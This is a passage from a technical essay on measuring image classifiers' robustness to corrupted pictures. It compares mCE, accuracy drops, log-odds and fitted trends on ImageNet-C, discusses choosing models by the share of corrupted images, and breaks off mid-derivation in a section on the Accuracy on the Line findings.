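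Supporters of controlled scores can reply that these rankings are useful for judging methods and were never meant for choosing products. C may lose so little accuracy because of some technique that would also help D, and a researcher would want to find it. This is a good reply, close to what Taori and colleagues say. But benchmarks often serve both purposes. Hendrycks and Dietterich write in their abstract that ImageNet-C shows "which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications," and for that purpose a ranking with C above D is wrong.

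Researchers can also control for other influences by choosing which models to compare, without changing the formula. A copy of the ImageNet-C project page on Ecosyste.ms has a leaderboard limited to ResNet-50 networks trained on the standard ImageNet set and tested at one image size. With the architecture and data fixed, a better mCE is much more likely to come from the training method. Clean accuracy can still vary between entries, and the leaderboard lists clean error in a separate column.

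### Reducing the drop by making clean accuracy worse

The drop from clean to corrupted accuracy shrinks when corrupted accuracy rises or when clean accuracy falls. A classifier that is right on 80 percent of clean pictures and 50 percent of corrupted ones has a drop of 30 points. If a component is added that recognizes clean pictures and replaces three in eight of the correct answers on them with wrong ones, clean accuracy falls to 50 percent and the drop disappears, though the classifier does no better on any corrupted picture.

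A training method can reduce the drop from clean to corrupted accuracy mainly by lowering clean accuracy. In the RobustBench table, training ResNet-50 only on stylized pictures reduces its drop by 17 points. Less than half a point of that comes from higher corrupted accuracy, and the rest comes from lower clean accuracy.

One remedy is to require that clean accuracy not fall. This blocks this kind of false progress, because a smaller drop from clean to corrupted accuracy then has to mean higher corrupted accuracy. But the rule is too strict. In the study by Taori and colleagues, DeepAugment and AugMix lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 0.3 points and raised its accuracy on corrupted pictures by 16.7 points. The rule would reject that network, although most people with any corrupted pictures to classify would prefer it. Like $\tau$, the rule also needs an original model to compare with.

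### Choosing a model when some pictures are corrupted

Whether such a trade is worth making depends on how many of the user's pictures are corrupted. Let $q$ be that share, $a$ a model's clean accuracy and $c$ its corrupted accuracy. The share of all pictures that it labels correctly is then

$$(1-q)\,a + q\,c \;=\; a - q\,(a-c).$$

The right-hand side subtracts the drop, $a-c$, from clean accuracy in proportion to $q$, so the drop can't be used to rank two models without also knowing their clean accuracies.

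Suppose model 1 has the smaller drop, and write $d_1$ and $d_2$ for the two drops. Model 1 is the better choice when

$$q > \frac{a_2 - a_1}{d_2 - d_1}.$$

The threshold for switching from the ordinary ResNet-50 to the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix is 0.3/17.0, or about 2 percent. Anyone with a larger share of corrupted pictures gains accuracy overall by switching, assuming their pictures resemble the test set.

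Two of the stylized networks are more closely matched. One was trained on stylized pictures and photographs together. The other had the same training followed by further training on photographs alone, which raised its accuracy on clean images and lowered it on corrupted ones. Their expected accuracies, in percent, are as follows.

| Share of pictures corrupted | Stylized pictures and photographs | The same, then photographs again |
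|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0 | 77.6 |
| 20 | 69.1 | 70.5 |
| 41 | 63.0 | 63.0 |
| 60 | 57.4 | 56.2 |
| 100 | 45.8 | 42.0 |

The first network has the smaller drop throughout, but it is the better choice only when more than about 41 percent of the pictures are corrupted. About 41 percent of the blind photographers' pictures are blurred, so on these figures it would hardly matter which of the two networks they used.

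The accuracy drops alone don't determine which model is better on a mix of clean and corrupted pictures. Suppose one model loses 10 points on corrupted pictures and another loses 20. If their clean accuracies are equal, the first is better as soon as any pictures are corrupted. If the second is 5 points more accurate on clean pictures, the first is better only when more than half are corrupted. If the second is 12 points more accurate on clean pictures, it is better however many are corrupted.

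Corrupted accuracy alone is also not enough to choose between models, unless all of the user's images are corrupted. The calculation is therefore a better argument for reporting clean and corrupted accuracy together than for relying on mCE.

mCE has a problem as an absolute score. It divides a model's errors on each corruption by AlexNet's, so one extra mistake on a picture with altered brightness counts about 1.6 times as much as one on a picture with impulse noise. A user would rather weight each corruption by how often it occurs. In the 2019 results, VGG-19 with batch normalization has a better mCE and a lower clean error than ResNet-18. But it mislabels about 61 percent of pixelated pictures, against 57 percent for ResNet-18, so someone whose pictures are mostly pixelated should choose ResNet-18.

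Some mistakes are also more expensive than others. A vehicle that misreads a sign in fog may have less time to recover than one that misreads it in sunshine. If an error on a corrupted picture costs $w$ times as much as one on a clean picture, the user should replace $q$ in the threshold rule with

$$\frac{wq}{1-q+wq}.$$

If 5 percent of pictures are corrupted and an error on one matters ten times as much as an error on a clean picture, accuracy on corrupted pictures gets a weight of about 34 percent instead of 5. This favors models that do well under corruption, but the user still needs to know the accuracy on both clean and corrupted pictures.

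The drop in accuracy is itself informative for one kind of user. People who have learned to trust a classifier in daylight may go on trusting it at night, and a large drop is a reason not to. This applies especially to the blind photographers, who can't tell which of their pictures are bad. But to decide how far to trust the classifier, they would still need to know how often it is right on bad pictures.

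These calculations assume that the test corruptions resemble the user's, which may not be true. Chiu and colleagues tested five existing programs for rating picture quality, some of them trained on artificially distorted pictures. None could separate the photographs people found recognizable from those they did not. Bad framing was also more common than blur, at 55.6 percent, and ImageNet-C contains nothing like it. Measuring accuracy on real photographs would be safer. *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (Bafghi and Gurari, 2023) provides 8,900 of them for testing ImageNet classifiers.

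### How far errors on corrupted pictures have fallen

Absolute scores on ImageNet-C have improved greatly since 2019, mainly through larger models and pretraining, in which a network learns from a very large set of images before being adapted to a particular task. *DINOv2* (2023) presents a family of networks pretrained on 142 million unlabeled images, with mCE falling from 54.4 for the smallest model to 28.2 for the largest. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) reports nearly identical figures for the three smaller sizes and also gives their clean accuracy. The table lists these results with two of the 2019 results and the newer figures from *DINOv3*, all as percentages.

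| Model | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (2019 results) | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| ResNeXt-101 (2019 results) | 79.0 | 62.2 |
| DINOv2, small | 81.2 | 54.3 |
| DINOv2, base | 83.4 | 42.8 |
| DINOv2, large | 86.3 | 31.4 |
| DINOv2, giant (as tested for *DINOv3*) | 87.3 | 24.1 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 19.6 |

DINOv3's mCE of 19.6 means that its error rate on corrupted pictures averages 19.6 percent of AlexNet's. AlexNet mislabels 92.3 percent of pictures with the hardest corruption, so DINOv3's average error on corrupted pictures can't be more than 18.1 percent, and it is probably about 15 or 16. DINOv3 therefore does better on noisy, blurred and foggy pictures than ResNet-50 did on the clean originals, where its error was 23.9 percent.

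The rows are not perfectly comparable. The largest DINOv2 model has an mCE of 28.2 in its own paper and 24.1 in *DINOv3*, which tested it on pictures 448 pixels wide. Differences of a few points may therefore come from the test procedure, but the fall from 76.7 to 19.6 is too large to explain that way.

Neither model size nor the number of training pictures fully explains the differences in mCE. EVA-CLIP has 18 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but its mCE of 33.0 in the same comparison is much worse than that of DINOv3, which has 7 billion. OpenCLIP learned from about 2 billion captioned web pictures, yet *DINOv2* reports an mCE of 45.3 for it.

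A network can even acquire much of this robustness by imitating another network. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* trains new networks to imitate DINOv2 using only the 1.2 million images in ImageNet. Its large network has almost the same clean accuracy as the DINOv2 model of that size (86.2 percent against 86.3) and a slightly better mCE (29.9 against 31.4).

Someone who wants to know why these models improved would have to separate the effects of size, data and training method, and would probably want a controlled score, but a user does not need to separate them. The objection that these models have in effect trained on the test corruptions also doesn't matter to a user, because someone with blurred pictures benefits from a model that has learned from blurred pictures.

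The choice between current models still depends on $q$. SigLIP 2 is 0.7 points more accurate than DINOv3 on clean pictures, but its mCE of 30.0 means roughly 8 points more error than DINOv3 on corrupted ones. DINOv3 is therefore the better choice when more than about 8 percent of pictures are corrupted. PEcore is 0.9 points more accurate than DINOv3 on clean pictures and has an mCE of 22.7, so the threshold for that pair is nearer 27 percent. These are rough estimates, and they may be too high, because the clean-accuracy gaps nearly disappear on ReaL, a version of the ImageNet test with corrected labels. DINOv3 and PEcore both score 90.4 percent on ReaL, and SigLIP 2 scores 90.5.

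The mCEs that Saxena and colleagues report for vision-language models are on a different scale from these. On MMBench, a test of questions about pictures, Qwen3-VL-30B has an mCE of 62.9 over 49 corruption types, measured relative to Gemma-3-12B. Gemma-3-12B answers 85.3 percent of the questions correctly when the pictures are clean.

A low mCE is also weak evidence of how a model will perform under untested conditions. In *Measuring and forecasting risks*, a call for research proposals, Steinhardt accepts that larger models generally do better under distribution shift and that pretraining often closes much of the gap. But he finds this unsatisfying because pretraining may help only where its data resembles the new conditions, which is unrealistic to expect in extreme or highly novel situations. He also cites early evidence that larger models do worse under some shifts. Controlling for clean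 accuracy on ImageNet-C would not solve either problem.

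## What subtracting, dividing and fitting a trend each assume

"Controlling for clean accuracy" can mean several calculations, and the choice among them can change which of two classifiers counts as more robust. AlexNet and ResNet-50 are a good test pair because the claim that robustness barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet is about networks like these.

The comparison needs each network's plain average error on corrupted pictures. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's error on each of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, which average 78.9 percent. Hendrycks and Dietterich give ResNet-50's errors as percentages of AlexNet's, so multiplying each percentage by AlexNet's error gives ResNet-50's error. On Gaussian noise it is 0.80 × 88.6, or 70.9 percent, and on altered brightness it is 0.57 × 56.5, or 32.2 percent. ResNet-50's average over the 15 corruptions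 is 61.0 percent.

| Measure | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | More robust network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 56.5% | 76.1% | |
| Corrupted accuracy | 21.1% | 39.0% | |
| Drop in accuracy | 35.4 points | 37.1 points | AlexNet, slightly |
| Share of clean accuracy kept | 37% | 51% | ResNet-50 |
| Fall in log-odds | 1.58 | 1.61 | Almost no difference |
| Rise in error, as a share of clean error | 81% | 155% | AlexNet, by a lot |

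The odds of a correct answer are the number of right answers per wrong one. AlexNet's odds are 1.30 on clean pictures, and corruption divides them by 4.9, to 0.27. ResNet-50's odds fall from 3.18 to 0.64, a factor of 5.0. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, the same quantity as the logit used for effective robustness, so dividing the odds by about five lowers the log-odds by 1.6.

All four calculations are correct. ResNet-50 loses a few more points of accuracy than AlexNet, but it starts with 20 more, so it keeps a larger share of its accuracy. It also starts with far fewer errors, so its added errors are very large relative to its clean error.

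The two close results are weak evidence because both can reverse. If the log-odds are calculated for each corruption and then averaged, they fall by 1.69 for AlexNet and 1.62 for ResNet-50, which reverses the models' order. The order by accuracy drop also reverses on the broader set of 38 corruptions that Taori and colleagues used, where AlexNet loses 35.0 points and ResNet-50 loses 34.5.

The measures don't always conflict. On altered brightness, ResNet-50 loses fewer points of accuracy than AlexNet, keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy and has a smaller fall in log-odds. On JPEG compression, both networks keep about 70 percent of their clean accuracy, but ResNet-50 loses 23 points and AlexNet loses 17.

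### The expectation in each formula

Every controlled score compares a model's corrupted accuracy with the accuracy it "should" have had. The formulas differ in where that expectation comes from. Write $a$ for clean accuracy and $c$ for corrupted accuracy, both as fractions. A set of equally robust models would satisfy one of these rules, depending on the score:

$$c = a-k \qquad \text{(every model loses the same number of points)}$$

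$$c = r\,a \qquad \text{(every model keeps the same fraction of its accuracy)}$$

$$\frac{c}{1-c} = \frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{a}{1-a} \qquad \text{(every model's odds shrink by the same factor)}$$

$$1-c = s\,(1-a) \qquad \text{(every model's errors multiply by the same factor)}$$

With the constants $k$, $r$, $m$ and $s$ set from AlexNet, one can calculate the corrupted accuracy expected of a network with ResNet-50's clean accuracy and AlexNet's robustness. ResNet-50's actual corrupted accuracy is 39.0 percent.

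| Rule | Expected corrupted accuracy | ResNet-50 compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of points lost | 40.7% | 1.7 points below |
| Same fraction of accuracy kept | 28.4% | 10.6 points above |
| Odds shrink by the same factor | 39.6% | 0.6 points below |
| Errors multiply by the same factor | 56.6% | 17.6 points below |

The expectations span 28 points, so the choice of rule matters more here than the 18-point difference between the two networks' corrupted accuracies.

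Some of the rules also fail at the extremes. If every model loses 35 points, a model with 30 percent clean accuracy should score −5 percent. If every model keeps 37 percent of its accuracy, a model with perfect clean accuracy should mislabel 63 percent of corrupted pictures. If errors always multiply by about 1.8, a model with 60 percent clean error should get 109 percent of corrupted pictures wrong. The odds rule always predicts a value between 0 and 100 percent, which is a reason to prefer it but not evidence that real networks follow it.

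Researchers use all of these rules except a fixed fall in log-odds, often without arguing for their choice. *RobustFormer* (2024), a paper on video and image models, defines two scores. Its "absolute robustness" is one minus the drop in accuracy, and its "relative robustness" is the share of clean accuracy kept. Both scores control for clean accuracy, although the first is called "absolute." AlexNet would score higher than ResNet-50 on absolute robustness (0.65 to 0.63) but lower on relative robustness (0.37 to 0.51).

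Dividing by clean accuracy is common in tests of models that answer questions about pictures. *BRUCE* (2026) measures the share of clean accuracy that a model loses. So does *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (2024), which says that this "decouples the base performance from the overall evaluation." Saxena and colleagues use both subtraction and division, measuring drops in percentage points but calling a failure severe if the drop exceeds a tenth of clean accuracy. A 5-point loss is severe for a model with 40 percent clean accuracy but not for one with 80 percent.

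Even one research group can choose different denominators. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) wanted to measure robustness independently of clean accuracy. They added random noise small enough that a perfect classifier could still label every picture correctly, and divided the change in accuracy by clean accuracy. In *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023) proposed a score for noise too faint to notice, and divided the rise in error by clean error instead. On ImageNet-C, the earlier formula would favor ResNet-50 and the later one would favor AlexNet.

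The later score, iCE, also shows how much a ratio can exaggerate an improvement. A standard DenseNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, had a clean error of 23.2 percent and an iCE of 12.4 percent. Training the same design on one kind of noise lowered iCE to −1.0 percent, meaning slightly fewer errors with faint noise than without, but raised clean error to 25.7 percent. Error on the faintly noisy pictures works out to 26.1 percent before and 25.4 percent after, so most of the improvement in iCE came from the higher clean error.

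Dividing by clean error makes more sense where accuracy has no natural ceiling or floor. *CrowdCC* (2026) tests programs that estimate how many people are in a picture, which are scored by their average miscount instead of accuracy. It reports the miscount on corrupted pictures, the percentage by which that exceeds the clean miscount, and a version of mCE that divides by the error of a fixed reference model. Readers can tell from the first number whether a program with a small percentage increase still counts poorly.

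### What a fitted trend adds

A fitted trend doesn't assume a rule in advance. It takes the expectation from a group of ordinary models. The line that Taori and colleagues fitted for corrupted pictures can be worked out from their published numbers, since a model's corrupted accuracy minus its effective robustness is the trend's prediction. For three of their robustness-trained networks, with clean accuracies of 72.7, 75.8 and 79.9 percent, the predictions are 38.5, 44.1 and 52.4 percent. On the logit scale these points lie on a straight line, which is approximately

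$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x) = 1.41\,\operatorname{logit}(x) - 1.85.$$

This line predicts 18.5 percent for AlexNet, which scored 21.6 percent on their test set, about three points above the line. It predicts 44.6 percent for ResNet-50, which scored 41.6 percent, about three points below the line. Comparing the networks by their distance from the line therefore favors AlexNet by about six points, although their log-odds fell by almost the same amount.

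The slope explains the difference. If corruption reduced every model's log-odds equally, the slope would be 1. A slope of 1.41 means that more accurate ordinary networks lose less on the log-odds scale. The line predicts a fall of 1.74 for AlexNet and 1.38 for ResNet-50. On this test set, AlexNet fell by 1.55, which is less than predicted, and ResNet-50 fell by 1.50, which is more.

The same line also gives reason to doubt the simpler scores. A network exactly on the trend keeps 33 percent of its accuracy when its clean accuracy is 56.5 percent, and 72 percent when its clean accuracy is 83 percent. Its drop shrinks from 38 points to 23. Both simple scores therefore improve with clean accuracy across ordinary networks, which is what they were supposed to prevent. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of object detectors, reports a linear relationship between the share of accuracy kept and absolute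 accuracy, even though it describes that share as "independent of absolute performance." Dividing removes the units of accuracy, but the result can still depend on how accurate the model is.

Still, how neutral the fitted trend is depends on the models used to fit it. Suppose someone in 2015 had fitted the line to AlexNet and three plain VGG networks (VGG-11, VGG-13 and VGG-16), using the accuracies Taori and colleagues later measured. The slope would have been about 0.7, and the line would have predicted 34 percent for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 would have been about seven points above this line, rather than three points below the trend. Four networks are too few for a serious fit, but they include the designs ResNet was competing with at the time.

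Later papers set the baseline differently. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reuses the baseline accuracies that Taori and colleagues collected, but fits the baseline to average accuracy over several shifted test sets. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) uses models trained from scratch on the reference dataset, and its baseline varies between experiments. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) fits separate lines to models trained on ImageNet and to models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned web photographs. Each choice may suit its paper's purpose, but 3 points of effective robustness in one paper need not mean the same as 3 points in another.

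The choice between the logit and probit scales matters less. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* uses the probit, which converts an accuracy into a position on a normal curve. On that scale, AlexNet falls by 0.97 and ResNet-50 by 0.99, again almost the same amount.

Ordinary models also scatter around the line. In the 2020 data, two standard networks, VGG-19 with batch normalization and NASNet-Mobile, have clean accuracies of 74.2 and 74.1 percent but score 37.9 and 44.8 percent on corrupted pictures. Neither had special robustness training, yet VGG-19 is about three points below the trend and NASNet-Mobile about four above. The three-point deviations of AlexNet and ResNet-50 are therefore within the ordinary range.

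*Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) tests for this problem by measuring how far the baseline models typically lie from the line. It calls a method's effective robustness significant only if the model is more than one standard deviation above the line. The method must also beat the original model on the shifted pictures. This threshold is better than treating every positive value as a success, but it is still low. If the scatter follows a normal curve, about one ordinary model in six would exceed it by chance.

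### Floors, ceilings and noisy measurements

A model can't lose more accuracy than it starts with. On impulse noise, AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56.5 to 7.7 percent, a loss of 49 points. ResNet-50 loses 53 points but is still 23 percent accurate. AlexNet's smaller drop is partly a floor effect, because its accuracy is too close to zero to fall much further. The classifier that always answers "goldfish" is the extreme case, since its accuracy starts near zero and corruption can't lower it.

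Division understates a model's loss when guessing alone earns a substantial score. On a test with two answer options, a model that falls from 60 percent to 50 is doing no better than chance, but it keeps 83 percent of its accuracy. Subtracting the guessing rate from both accuracies before dividing would fix this, though the correction hardly matters on ImageNet, where guessing scores only 0.1 percent. *Robust Onion* points out that very severe corruption causes a different problem, because every model's accuracy approaches zero and the ratio stops distinguishing between them.

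The accuracy floor also affects fitted trends. The ResNet-50 that Taori and colleagues trained on defocus blur has a clean accuracy of 31.9 percent, far below AlexNet's. Extended down to that level, the trend predicts about 5 percent accuracy on corrupted pictures, but the network scores 18.2 percent. Its effective robustness would be about 13 points, almost as high as that of the much better network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. Some of this robustness is real, since the network was trained on one of the test corruptions. But it's hard to say how much, because the trend was fitted without any ordinary models at that accuracy.

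At the top of the scale, wrong or debatable labels on some ImageNet pictures limit how high measured clean accuracy can go. A network that improves further may gain little measured accuracy on clean pictures while its accuracy on corrupted ones still rises. A controlled score would then count a general improvement as robustness. Dividing by clean error is especially unstable near this limit. A model whose error rises from 1 percent on clean pictures to 3 percent on corrupted ones has a relative increase of 200 percent, while one whose error rises from 40 to 60 percent has an increase of only 50 percent.

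Clean accuracy is also measured with some error. For a network like ResNet-50, the standard error on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures is about 0.2 points, which is too small to matter for most purposes. The error is larger on smaller sets. ImageNet-Vid-Robust, one of the video sets in the 2020 study, has 1,109 main frames, so the standard error at 70 percent accuracy is 1.4 points.

If a model scores above its true clean accuracy by chance, subtraction makes its drop look larger. In a fitted trend, random error in clean accuracy flattens the slope. This effect is negligible when the baseline models range as widely in accuracy as AlexNet to EfficientNet. But if their true accuracies had a standard deviation of only 2 points, an independent error of 1.4 points in each would flatten the slope by about a third. This is a worst case, because models tested on the same images share much of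 their error, and error that shifts all the points equally doesn't change the slope.

### When accuracy and robustness have a common cause

Adjusting for clean accuracy, whatever the formula, may remove some of the effect that researchers want to measure. Accuracy on clean pictures and accuracy on foggy ones probably both depend on the quality of the network's internal representations, and the first does not in itself cause the second. A new design that improves those representations will raise clean and corrupted accuracy together, so subtracting the gain that clean accuracy predicts would remove a real benefit of the design.

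Taori and colleagues write that clean accuracy "acts as a confounder." Strictly, a confounder influences both the treatment and the outcome, as when sicker patients are more likely both to receive a drug and to die. Here the treatment is a design or training method, which researchers choose before the network has any clean accuracy. Clean accuracy is therefore a result of the treatment, and is closer to a mediator, a step through which the treatment affects the outcome, or at least to a sign of one.

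A small model makes the consequence clear. Let $h$ stand for the quality of a network's representations, and suppose that

$$\operatorname{logit}(a) = h, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(c) = b\,h + g,$$

where $g$ is whatever helps on corrupted pictures only. A new method raises $h$ by $\delta$ and $g$ by $\gamma$. Its total effect on corrupted accuracy, on the logit scale, is $b\delta + \gamma$. A trend with slope $b$ attributes $b\delta$ to clean accuracy and leaves $\gamma$, which is the direct effect.

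The total effect is how much more often the network would be right on corrupted pictures if we switched to this method. The direct effect is how much of that gain would remain if clean accuracy had stayed the same. Neither can substitute for the other, and they can have opposite signs.

FixResNet-50, an example from the 2020 data, is a ResNet-50 that corrects a mismatch between the apparent size of objects in training and in testing. The correction raises clean accuracy from 76.1 to 79.0 percent and corrupted accuracy from 41.6 to 43.3 percent, a total effect of 1.7 points on corrupted pictures. But the trend predicts 50.4 percent corrupted accuracy for a network with 79.0 percent clean accuracy, so effective robustness falls from −3 to −7. The change helps users, but it is of little use to a researcher looking for robustness techniques.

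Training set size is a similar case. According to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), adding more pictures of the same kind raises accuracy but does not change effective robustness under natural shifts, so the total effect is positive and the direct effect is about zero. Someone who looked only at the controlled score might conclude that collecting more pictures does not help robustness.

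Supporters of adjustment can reply that they want to measure only the direct effect, so $b\delta$ should be removed. I don't think the causal objection defeats this reply, but it shows that the direct effect is harder to measure than it looks. The adjustment works only if the networks being compared don't differ in other ways. If they also differ in size, training data or input resolution, and these affect corrupted accuracy directly, the adjusted result combines $\gamma$ with those other influences.

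A causal diagram doesn't by itself settle whether a robustness metric should adjust for accuracy. Drenkow and colleagues base their account of robustness on a diagram of how images are produced, from the scene and the weather to the camera and the file format. The diagram helps define what counts as a corruption, but it doesn't include a classifier's clean accuracy, so it doesn't help decide whether to adjust for it.

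Statisticians had a version of this dispute long before robustness research on neural networks. Lord (1967), in *A Paradox in the Interpretation of Group Comparisons*, imagined a university that weighs its students in September and June to study the effect of its dining-hall diet. Neither the men's average weight nor the women's changes. One statistician compares the changes and finds no difference between the sexes. Another uses regression to compare men and women who started at the same weight, and finds that the men gained more. Both calculations are right. The first resembles subtracting clean accuracy, which fixes the slope at 1, and the second resembles fitting a trend, which estimates the slope from data. Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change": Or Should We?*, argued that raw gain scores are rarely useful and that researchers should usually frame their questions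 some other way. Adjusting for clean accuracy is harder to justify than adjusting for September weight, because September weight comes before the diet, while clean accuracy comes after the training method has had its effect.

### Comparisons that need less adjustment

If two models have the same clean accuracy, subtraction, division, log-odds and a rising fitted trend all rank them by their corrupted accuracy. Comparing models at equal clean accuracy therefore avoids most of the argument about formulas. Hendrycks and Dietterich come close to this with Multigrid networks and MSDNets, which process a picture at several scales at once. Both have a clean error of 24.6 percent, slightly worse than ResNet-50's 23.9, so clean accuracy can't explain why their mCEs are lower, at 73.3 and 73.6 against 76.7.

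Matching requires models with similar clean accuracy, and suitable pairs may not exist. A ResNet-50 with standard training is far more accurate than AlexNet. One could stop its training early or give it less data until its clean accuracy fell to AlexNet's 56.5 percent, but it would no longer be the network that people use. Matching also holds fixed clean accuracy, which is a consequence of the method, so it measures a direct effect and has the limits of any such measure.

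Holding the architecture fixed is easier, but clean accuracy can still vary. On the ResNet-50 leaderboard in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*, clean error ranges from 17.9 to 25.4 percent. One entry, ANT, has almost the same clean error as the baseline (23.9 against 23.85 percent) but a much lower mCE (63 against 76.7), so it would show a large improvement under every method of adjustment.

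Baseline scores can vary even for the same network. On the leaderboard, Patch Uniform, which adds noise to patches of the training pictures, has an mCE of 74.3, only 2.4 points better than the standard baseline. But according to the leaderboard's notes, it started from a ResNet-50 with an mCE of 80.6, so the method lowered mCE by 6.3 points. The fairest comparison is between networks that one team trained in the same way, with and without the method. This works well for training methods but is little help in comparing architectures, such as AlexNet and ResNet-50.

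*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) suggests using ranks instead. It ranks a group of models by clean accuracy and again by corrupted accuracy, and treats the change in a model's rank as a sign of robustness. This requires no choice between points, fractions and log-odds. Among the eleven networks in the 2019 results, DenseNet-121 moves from fifth on clean error to fourth on mCE, and ResNet-50 moves from fourth to fifth. But ranks don't reflect the size of a gap, and they depend on which other models are in the group. If AlexNet and ResNet-50 were the only two, neither would change rank, and they would be scored as equally robust.

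Another approach combines the two accuracies into one number. Bennabhaktula, Alegre and colleagues (2024), in *PushPull-Net*, changed the first layer of a ResNet so that it suppresses responses where the pattern it detects is missing. The stronger they made this suppression, the better the network did on corrupted pictures and the worse it did on clean ones. To find the best compromise, they calculated a net reduction in error,

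$$R_{\mathrm{net}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{E_0 - E}{E_0} + \lambda\,\frac{M_0 - M}{M_0}\right),$$

where $E$ is clean error, $M$ is plain average error on corrupted pictures, and the subscript 0 marks the baseline network. The weight $\lambda$ (which they write as $\beta$) sets how much a reduction in corrupted error counts.

Bennabhaktula and colleagues tried two weights on a 100-category version of ImageNet. With $\lambda = 1$, equal percentage reductions in clean and corrupted error count equally. With $\lambda = M_0/E_0$, which was 2.81 for their baseline, reductions in corrupted error count for more, on the assumption that they are harder to achieve. Variants with a fixed strength of suppression raised clean error from 20.7 percent to about 25 percent, a relative increase of a fifth, and cut corrupted error by about 7 percent relative to the baseline. This is clearly a net loss with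 a weight of 1 but close to break-even with a weight of 2.81. They report that almost all their variants show a net gain with the larger weight. A variant that learns its own strength of suppression shows a net gain with either weight.

The formula is easier to judge once it is rearranged. Setting $\lambda = M_0/E_0$ turns it into

$$R_{\mathrm{net}} = \frac{(E_0-E)+(M_0-M)}{2E_0},$$

so one point of clean error counts exactly as much as one point of corrupted error. Models then rank as they would for a user with half of all pictures corrupted. With $\lambda = 1$, they rank as they would for a user with about 26 percent corrupted. So this is not a controlled score at all. It is a weighted average of two absolute scores, and a user who knows the real share of corrupted pictures can choose a better weight. Measured against AlexNet, ResNet-50 has a net reduction of 0.34 with the first weight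 and 0.43 with the second, a large improvement either way, because it makes fewer errors on both kinds of picture.

Plotting corrupted accuracy against clean accuracy avoids choosing a weight or a formula. Readers can see that ResNet-50 is better than AlexNet on both measures, and can draw whatever trend they find convincing. On the ResNet-50 leaderboard, Assemble-ResNet50 beats eight of the other nine entries on both clean error and mCE. The exception is DeepAugment with AugMix, which has a lower mCE (53.6 against 56.5) but a higher clean error (24.2 percent against 17.9). The difference in mCE is worth roughly 2.3 points of error on corrupted pictures, so Assemble-ResNet50 is the better choice unless more than about three-quarters of the pictures are corrupted.

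## How well clean accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

Controlling for clean accuracy makes sense only if clean accuracy predicts accuracy under shift fairly well but not perfectly. A separate robustness score would be unnecessary if clean accuracy determined accuracy under shift exactly, and there would be nothing to subtract if the two were unrelated. Researchers have found shifts close to each extreme, as well as shifts where the models that do best on clean images do worst on shifted ones.

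### Three thousand models near a line

The best evidence that clean accuracy is nearly sufficient to predict accuracy under shift comes from *Accuracy on the Line*. John Miller and eight colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from older methods such as nearest neighbors and random forests to recent deep networks, and ran about 100,000 evaluations. For each pair of test sets, they plotted in-distribution accuracy against out-of-distribution accuracy on probit-scaled axes and fitted a straight line. The table gives most of their results. CIFAR-10 is a set of small pictures in 10 categories.

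| Training data | Shifted test set | Models | $R^2$ of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same categories with ImageNet pictures | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Altered brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite pictures, 2002–2013 | Satellite pictures, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
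| Computer-drawn objects | The same objects on unfamiliar surfaces | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, pretrained networks | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, networks trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Models usually lose some accuracy under shift even when the fit is close, but one can predict how much from their clean accuracy. Earlier theory had only put a limit on the gap between clean and shifted accuracy. That limit grew with the difference between the datasets, so the theory allowed two models with equal clean accuracy to perform very differently under a large shift.

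Changing how a model is trained hardly affects the line. Miller and colleagues varied model size and training settings, trained some models on as little as 1 percent of CIFAR-10, and tested networks after every pass through the data. On CIFAR-10.2, each of these changes moved models along the same line, with an $R^2$ of 0.99. They conjecture that for shifts like this one, the shifted accuracy of any conventionally trained model is within one percentage point of the line. Where that holds, the effective robustness of such models is about zero, and an absolute score mostly reflects their clean accuracy.

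The wildlife result is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary lists the networks trained from scratch among the precise trends, although their $R^2$ is only 0.536. Some of the scatter is measurement error. When the researchers fixed one training setting, every network trained from scratch except AlexNet was within its margin of error of the line.

### Why models fall on a line

*Accuracy on the Line* also offers a simple mathematical model in which a line appears. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and a picture is a list of $d$ numbers. Pictures of one class are scattered around a point $\mu$ and pictures of the other around $-\mu$, with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and answers according to the sign of the total. Its accuracy is

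$$\mathrm{acc}_1 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, whose inverse is the probit.

Now let the shift move the center of the first class to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, with the other class opposite it, and change the spread to $\gamma\sigma$. Here $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1. Substituting these into the formula gives

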